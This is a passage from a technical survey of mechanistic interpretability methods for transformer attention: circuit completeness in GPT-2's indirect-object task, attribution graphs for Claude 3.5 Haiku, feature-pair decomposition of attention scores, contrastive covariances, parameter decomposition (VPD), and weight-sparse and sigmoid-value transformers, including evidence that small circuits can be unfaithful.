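To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts. The average keeps what these prompts share, such as the presence of a name in a certain place, but not which name it is. The score difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact and did not explain their part in the task.

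A circuit can score this high and still be missing parts. When the researchers removed all the name movers from the full model, the score difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two performed alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) traces most incompleteness to alternatives of this kind. If either of two paths is enough for the right answer, a search that favors small circuits will keep one and discard the other, and trying every combination of components soon becomes impractical.

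Wang and colleagues used the circuit to correctly predict how GPT-2 would respond to unfamiliar prompts. GPT-2 identifies the wrong name by detecting that it is repeated, so repeating the right name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of the other name gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

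In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 2022 circuit and three circuits found by automated methods also account for GPT-2's natural mistakes. When GPT-2 was right, the circuits agreed with it on 97.3% to 99.5% of prompts, but they reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The 2022 circuit reproduced 15.2%. Because there were only two candidate names, that circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong.

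The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls, so the sensitivity of close calls to small disturbances does not fully explain it. They also showed that much of the missing computation lay in attention heads that the circuit left out. Restoring heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads changed the name movers' queries and others changed their keys, so the 2022 circuit was missing part of what determines where its most important heads attend.

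The model made only 225 errors on the 26,000 new prompts, so they would barely affect an average over all the prompts. But for safety, the rare failures may be what a researcher most wants to explain.

Patching results also depend on the assumptions behind the search. According to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), automated methods tend to treat a component as equally relevant at every position, so they can miss mechanisms that differ between positions. Weight sharing makes a similar assumption nearly correct in a convolutional network. The assumption clearly fails in the name task, because different heads act at the second "John" and at the last token.

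### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads are coarse units, and the 2022 circuit did not explain what happens inside the MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that these layers are hard to analyze partly because an interpretable feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear step. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the layer's neurons with sparse features, whose input and output directions a researcher can multiply with other weights.

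Ameisen and colleagues combined transcoders with frozen attention to produce what they call attribution graphs. They studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, at that time one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their transcoder features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. The largest sets had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. To make a graph for one prompt, the researchers:

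1. run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors and the active features;
2. add an error node at each layer and token for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the output matches the original exactly;
3. calculate the direct effect of each active feature, token and error node on each later feature and on the output;
4. remove nodes and connections with little influence on the prediction.

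For a source feature at one token and a target feature at a later one, the effect through a single head is:

effect = f × A × (r · W_OV d)

Here f is the source feature's activation, A is the recorded attention from the target's token to the source's, d is the direction the source writes and r is the direction the target reads. If f is 4, A is 0.5 and the product in brackets is 0.6, the effect is 1.2. The bracket contains only weights, so its value is the same for every text, whereas f and A come from this prompt. The target's total input before its threshold is the sum of the effects of all heads, chains of heads and direct connections.

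In one example, Haiku calculates 36 + 59. The graph has one path that finds the approximate size of the answer and another that finds its last digit. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit but gave the last digit of 9 + 9, as if it had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The two paths seem to be real, although the graph did not predict the exact effect of reversing features in one of them.

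Because the error nodes force the graph's output to match the model's, the match is no evidence that the graph has the right mechanism. Without them, and with attention calculated as usual, the small model's transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, with easy ones excluded. Interventions give better evidence. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Disturbing a feature had roughly similar effects in the model and its substitute one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers.

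Researchers also measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and how much from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A graph can score well on this measure by having more features, which also gives a person more to read. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared transcoders, and one design came second on such a score although it reproduced the MLP outputs least accurately. It had 452 active features per token, and the additional features gave the graph more paths that avoided error nodes.

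Attribution graphs are slow to read. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping and gets useful results on a small set of graphs. Its method ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, all of which a person would use.

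### What frozen attention leaves out

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, which is correct but explains almost nothing, because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. The 2021 analysis of induction heads had explained this for a two-layer model, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could count as a step backward in this respect.

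The omission is worse when the mechanism is unknown. The researchers also asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the "B" in the answer to the "B" in the question, but it left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer through the attention pattern, which the graph treats as given. The researchers consider their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. Their interventions also miss effects on the attention pattern, because they kept attention fixed while changing features.

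*DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1 but still treats attention as constant, leaving the causes of the attention pattern to future work.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

A head's score is a product of the query token's vector, the QK matrix and the key token's vector. If both vectors are sums of features, one can multiply out the product, much as Kamoda and colleagues did with tokens and positions in GPT-2's first layer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream:

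score = Σ fₘ gₙ (dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ), plus terms for constants and errors

The sum runs over every pair of a feature m on the query token, with activation fₘ and direction dₘ, and a feature n on the key token, with activation gₙ and direction dₙ. In one variant of the "Aunt Sally" text, the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Mary". Haiku continues it with "Sue". The researchers found the features below, but the numbers are invented.

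| On the second "Mary" | On "Sue" | Activations | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Name of aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "Mary" | Name of aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | Token after "Mary" | 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

The heads match on the preceding token, as in classic induction, and at the same time independently match on meaning. An explanation based on induction alone would have left out the match on meaning.

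Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each connection in a graph. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so they placed features at every layer and traced one layer at a time. Unlike with transcoders, the resulting connections through MLP layers are not linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

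On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward matched features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads and let the rest of the computation respond, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for an aunt. The researchers suspect they needed so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

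In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with features for a correct answer. Moving those features to another option's keys could change Haiku's choice. The researchers could not explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

The researchers' most surprising result came from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads responded in the same way to correct and incorrect sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

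The eigenvalues of the QK matrix, which can be computed from the weights without running the model, supported this reading. They were mostly positive for the heads that attend to a fit and mostly negative for those that attend to a clash. Finding these heads, however, required running the model on a prompt.

Explaining one token's score doesn't fully explain the attention, because softmax compares scores across tokens. A full explanation would have to cover the tokens with low scores as well as the one with the highest. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. The number of feature pairs is another difficulty, since a single score has 10,000 of them when each token has 100 active features.

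Other researchers have also tried replacing the attention layers. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, breaks attention into sparse units, each of which has its own attention pattern and moves a narrow range of information. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used these units with transcoders to draw a graph of induction in a two-layer model, including why the units attended where they did. In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced complete replacement models of this kind in its software package *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* now lets anyone produce these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and see which pairs of features led a unit to attend where it did. Replacing attention as well adds a second source of error, and a substitute that gives the right outputs may still work differently from the original.

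### Contrastive covariances

Every method that relies on a dictionary of features is limited by what the dictionary contains. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a way to find what a head matches on without training a dictionary. The researcher chooses a property, such as the category of a word, and collects queries along with keys that match them on that property and keys that do not. For each query-key pair, the researcher multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of the key to get a table, then averages the tables separately for matching and non-matching pairs. The contrastive covariance is the difference between the two averages.

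Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated and is 1 or −1 equally often.

```
   matching         not matching        difference

    1   0             −1   0               2   0
    0   0              0   0               0   0
```

Subtracting one table from the other cancels everything unrelated to category, since that part is the same in both. Singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the directions that encode category in the queries and in the keys. The number of large singular values, here one, is the number of dimensions category takes up.

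The researchers first trained single attention heads on an artificial task with two known properties. When the head had enough dimensions for both properties, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. When the head had too few, the properties overlapped and the method gave the wrong count, so superposition is a problem inside a head as well as in the residual stream.

The next experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. One examined attention heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, was represented in a single dimension. Swapping two tokens' components in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than swapping their components in five random dimensions. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use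 other information.

Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine labeled boxes and ask where one of them is. An attention head could find the right box by the object's place in the order or by its identity. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it. The attention score is linear in the query, so the researchers could divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. On one prompt, this showed that the order part raised a head's score for the wrong box, an error that may not be visible after softmax.

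The method takes little compute and its results are easy to test, but it can only find properties that someone has thought of. It would probably not have led anyone to the heads that check whether a banana is yellow. It also involves the weights less than the other methods do, because it works on recorded queries and keys, which reflect the weights only indirectly.

### One prompt or every input

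Researchers can also trace attention without choosing properties in advance, by taking directions from the QK matrix. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split each head's QK matrix into singular directions and record what every earlier component wrote along each direction on one prompt. They remove these signals in order of importance until the head stops attending to a given token. The removed signals explain the attention, and the researchers repeat the procedure from the components that wrote them. The method needs one run of the model, with no second prompt or substitute layers.

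*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers some evidence that singular directions can be meaningful, which Ahmad and colleagues had no formal reason to expect. In a toy model, a few directions accounted for a head's score only when the features it was meant to match were present. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals they found, then tested whether each description picked out the right examples. The descriptions did so reliably for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B.

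They traced the indirect-object circuit separately for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into distinct groups. In GPT-2, the group depended largely on which name came first, and in Pythia on smaller differences in wording. Heads received different signals in different groups and so identified the right name in different ways. The models reused many of the same heads when the prompts were translated into other languages, but often with signals specific to one language. A circuit averaged over many prompts, like the one from 2022, can therefore combine several mechanisms into one that the model may not use on any single prompt.

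A graph that explains one prompt may not apply to the next, so several projects try to find more general descriptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes heads with general rules, such as "if one feature occurs and another follows later, a certain output becomes more or less likely." These rules are much like the skip-trigrams of one-layer models, with features in place of tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how a head behaves across the full range of texts, so that a researcher can check whether an interpretation from one prompt holds elsewhere.

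Ameisen and colleagues tried to use activations to help interpret weights. They ran their 18-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and selected the 2,931 features that were active on at least ten of them. Interference made virtual weights hard to interpret across all the model's features, but most of the connections among the selected features made sense. Features for pairs such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" fed features for answers ending in 5 in every sum with those digits, not just 36 + 59.

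The activations were used only to choose which weights to read, much as the Circuits researchers used photographs and feature visualizations to label a channel before reading its kernels. The list of weights contains only direct connections at a single token. Adding the connections that run through attention would require knowing when each head attends from one number to the other.

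## Decomposing or training transformer weights to be readable

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 change the form of a transformer's weights, rather than only choosing which weights to read. Some split the matrices of a trained transformer into simpler pieces, and others train new transformers under constraints meant to make individual weights readable.

InceptionV1's kernels are a useful standard for judging these projects. Its early neurons had few enough strong connections for a person to examine, the channels at both ends of a connection usually had clear labels, and each weight meant the same thing in every image.

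### Splitting matrices into pieces

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire published adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It extends two methods from 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which researchers had tried mostly on toy models. All three assume that a network needs only some of its weights on any one input, and they look for the parts of the weights that the network uses together.

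VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one piece that takes the dot product of the input with v and multiplies u by the result. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. Unlike in singular value decomposition, the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can match features in superposition.

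Many different sums add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, VPD uses data:

1. A second network takes the model's activations on a text and rates each piece from 0 to 1 at each token. A rating of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove it.
2. The training procedure multiplies each piece by a number between its rating and 1. A piece rated 1 stays whole, while a piece rated 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
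3. The procedure picks some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that changes the model's predictions most.
4. It then adjusts the pieces and ratings to keep the predictions close to the original's while keeping the ratings low.

VPD is adversarial because it searches for the most damaging combination, whereas SPD used only random numbers. To see why this search matters, suppose piece A adds 4 to a token's score, B adds 5 and C subtracts 5.

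| Pieces left in | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| A and B | 9 |
| A and C | −1 |

B and C are both active, but their effects cancel, so removing both together doesn't change the score. A method that tested only that removal would rate both as unnecessary. An adversarial search would find that removing just one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to rate both as necessary.

The same test prevents a decomposition from memorizing the data. Without it, the decomposition could contain a separate piece for every text, which gave the right output on that text and had a rating of 0 on all others. These pieces would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from them. With VPD, the adversary could switch them on in the wrong texts and spoil the output.

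### About 10,000 pieces

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 were in use. Processing each token required an average of 205 of these, or about 2%.

To measure how much of the model the pieces captured, the researchers calculated the prediction loss without the remainder Δ. They also worked out how much of its original training the model had needed to reach that loss.

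| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the highly rated ones reproduce it much less well by themselves. Removing the wrong set of supposedly unnecessary pieces can also severely damage the model. The researchers searched for such sets and measured the change in predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Complete robustness may not be the right goal, because an adversary can also break a correct decomposition by exploiting interference among unused pieces. Braun and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough.

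The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match the output of each layer. When they trained both methods on the same objective, VPD's advantage disappeared. VPD's results did, however, depend less on the choice of training objective than the transcoders' did.

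The methods differed more clearly when they were given more capacity. Larger transcoders split broad features into narrower ones, but VPD used about the same number of pieces whether it had half or four times the usual capacity. This suggests that the number reflects the model rather than the method's settings.

### Attention pieces that span several heads

An attention layer's query, key and value matrices are each a stack of the corresponding matrices from all its heads. A VPD piece covers the whole stack, so it can belong to one head or to several. In the model's second layer, most query and key pieces had substantial weights in every head.

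Splitting both matrices also splits the attention score. With the rotary encoding that this model uses, the score in one head is:

score = Σ (v_Q · xᵢ)(v_K · xⱼ) × (u_Qᵀ R(j − i) u_K), summed over all pairs of a query piece and a key piece

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the normalized vectors of the two tokens, R is the rotation for the distance between them, and each u is the part of the piece that belongs to this head. The first two factors depend on the tokens, while the last contains only weights and has one value for each distance. For a given head and pair of pieces, these values form a row indexed by relative position, much like a one-dimensional convolution kernel.

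The second layer used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs, far fewer than the 589,824 entries in a head's QK matrix at each distance. To know whether a pair raises or lowers attention, a reader also needs the usual sign of each piece's activation, which Braun and colleagues took from data.

They examined four of these pairs closely.

| Query piece responds to | Key piece responds to | What the head attends to | Where |
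|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | The last few tokens | Five of the six heads, some weakly |
| Nearly every token | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks | Earlier boundaries in the text | Nearly all heads, at different distances |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "it" | "it", from a later verb | Mainly one head |
| "is", "seems" and similar verbs | "there", "here", "it" | "there" or "here", from a later verb | Mainly one head |

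In the pair that handles attention to recent tokens, the query piece is needed on 97% of tokens and the key piece on almost 100%, so the pair's contribution should depend mostly on the distance between tokens. It is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative farther back, as expected from a head that attends to the previous token.

The researchers checked this explanation by removing query pieces from the model one at a time. Removing the piece in question greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others hardly changed average attention. That piece is also in the pair for punctuation, so they ran a narrower test on individual prompts, subtracting only one pair's contribution from the scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or large.

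One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Someone studying heads individually would label it a previous-token head and could easily miss that the same two pieces produce similar attention in other heads. This duplication may exist because each head can read only 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads with similar patterns could move more information than one. The heads seemed to read mostly different directions, but the measurements were close to what random matrices would give.

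The pairs for verbs depend much more on the text. The query piece is strongly active on most verbs of this kind, but it usually affects the output only if a word such as "it" or "there" came earlier, so it has little effect in "she is". A verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the detector is crude. Braun and colleagues found these roles by studying the strengths and a selection of prompts, so the evidence is weaker than for the previous-token pair.

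After the weights are split, the strength between two pieces is the same in every text, but whether one token attends to another still depends on which pieces are active on them and on competition from other tokens. VPD does restore two properties of the convolutional case within this layer. The connections are few enough to list, and many of the units at both ends have understandable labels. This layer may be an unusually easy case, however, since it had only 848 pieces in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other three.

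### Explaining and editing a prediction

Braun and colleagues also traced how pieces in different layers produce a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserved this prediction, once with an adversary and once without.

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability with an adversary choosing |
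|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and others detect the verb and make a pronoun likely. But when the adversary can bring back some of the removed pieces, the prediction fails, because the six pieces can't suppress other paths that make different words more likely. Braun and colleagues think many published circuits probably have this weakness, since most researchers have tested them without an adversary.

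The larger set is more trustworthy but much harder to understand, and the researchers did not try to interpret all of it. The connections they drew between layers are gradients measured on one prompt, so they don't capture how the non-linear steps respond to larger changes. Fixed strengths like those found inside the attention layer are therefore not yet available for the whole network.

Editing a piece is another way to test its label. One piece in the third layer's MLP writes to the residual stream after the model reads the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". It is mostly inactive on other colons. The researchers replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit made "o" much more likely in the intended places and had some effect on other text.

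The researchers compared the edit with a small trained correction to the same matrix. When trained on 10 examples, the correction disturbed nearby text less than the edit did but disturbed text in general more. When trained on 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They had chosen emoticons because several pieces dealt almost exclusively with them. The edit supports the label for what the piece reads, but it is a much easier test than rebuilding the curve circuit by hand.

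### Training with most weights at zero

Another way to get a short list of connections is to train a model that has few of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

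Zero weights make the individual coordinates of a sparse transformer's residual stream more meaningful. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but in a sparse one it would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Training for sparsity therefore favors aligning features with individual coordinates, which a reader can then label much like channels in InceptionV1.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still gave good predictions when every unit outside it stayed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

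The clearest example is a circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote, whether single or double, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.

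| Earlier token | Key | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | High | Positive | The head promotes a double quote |
| Opening single quote | High | Negative | The head promotes a single quote |
| Other text | Low | Little effect | The head mostly ignores it |

The query is nearly constant, so the head attends to an opening quote wherever it is. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value on all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query.

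Reading this circuit comes closer to reading a convolutional circuit than anything in an ordinary transformer. The connections are few, the neurons have simple labels, and each weight has a clear purpose. The attention pattern still changes with the input, but the rule that produces it fits in one sentence. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so someone might have been able to find the circuit without knowing the task.

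Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. One head averages an open-bracket signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. This happened in both the circuit and the full model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to make errors, as expected.

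This circuit would have been harder to find from the weights alone. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more. In more complicated tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the absence of interference weights as a major advantage of this approach. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found short descriptions for individual weights in weight-sparse models but not in the ordinary models they tested, which gives some support to the idea that the surviving weights are meaningful.

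Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, partly because chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the leading systems.

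Sparse models might still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with simple maps, called bridges, that convert one model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on the ends of code lines had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but not that they use the same weights to compute them.

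### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A small circuit is only useful if the model really works that way. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the approach with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less.

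Drori then checked whether the search was creating circuits instead of finding existing ones. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the right answers to the nonsensical "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, but it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

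The circuit for the sensible version contained no query or key nodes, so its head spread attention evenly over the text, whereas the original model's head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit could still retrieve the name because the values it kept were strong on names and weak everywhere else. A reader of this circuit would correctly learn what information moves but would be completely wrong about how the model selects it.

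Some nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another detected questions only after Drori removed the rest of the network.

The most worrying result was that many circuits failed on new inputs. In prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", the model should continue with the pronoun for the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders, and 77 of 100 searches reached the required accuracy. Many of the resulting circuits simply output the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which works on those prompts but fails when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

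Drori removed nodes by setting their activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged performance. This shows that the parts they kept matter, but important parts could still be missing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with real ones from other texts.

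In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen the same problem with parameter decomposition recommends letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, as VPD does. Another commenter had generally found smaller circuits with averages than with zeros, the opposite of Drori's result, but thought the evidence of changed roles was very clear.

Drori blames the search for circuits, not the training of sparse weights. The query and key weights missing from the circuit were still in the model, so someone reading the model's weights directly could have found them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem by studying each weight in the complete model, but explaining weights one at a time does not explain how they work together.

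### Making a head's values readable

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, proposes a much smaller change to attention. An ordinary head calculates a token's value as W_V x, where the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Oskin passes them through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

v = sigmoid(W_V x)

Each of these numbers, or value channels, can now act as a detector that is close to 1 when a feature is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The queries, keys and attention pattern work as before.

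The sigmoid also prevents W_V and W_O from merging into a single OV matrix. Mixing the value channels in W_V and undoing the mixing in W_O would now change the head's output, so an individual channel can have its own meaning.

Oskin adds two penalties during training to encourage clear detectors. The first is the sum of all the values, which pushes them toward 0. The second is the sum of v(1 − v), which is largest when a value is 0.5 and so pushes values toward 0 or 1. The first penalty would have little effect in an ordinary head, because the model could shrink its values and enlarge W_O to compensate.

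Oskin first tried to make each head's output readable by tying it directly to the vocabulary. The heads then learned to produce the same output for every text, which reflected only how common each word was. The new design therefore restricts what a head detects and leaves its output unrestricted.

The experiments used 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. Some models applied the sigmoid to every head, and others applied it to only some heads. One variant combined pairs of detectors into explicit logical operations, such as "A and not B". With only the first penalty, 44% to 62% of the value channels were selective, depending on the design. A channel was selective if its value varied with the text and was within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of the tokens. Selective channels were most common in the deeper layers.

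The penalties directly encourage values near 0 and 1, but a selective channel isn't necessarily understandable. Oskin looked at the words that most activated each channel in a sample of selective ones. Only about half of these channels had a clear meaning, and the rest were polysemantic. One of the clear channels responded to abstract nouns such as "mind" and "love", and another to words for people.

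Most versions performed about as well as an ordinary model. The largest drop came from applying the plain sigmoid to every head with only the first penalty, which reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 25.4% to 21.4%. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy to 23.1%. Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Even so, the loss in performance is tiny compared with that from training sparse weights.

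The design labels some value channels, but it does not limit how many weights lead into or out of them. W_O still writes to unlabeled residual stream coordinates, so a reader would have a label for only one end of each connection. Oskin does not change the queries and keys because anyone can already plot an attention pattern, but a plot doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.
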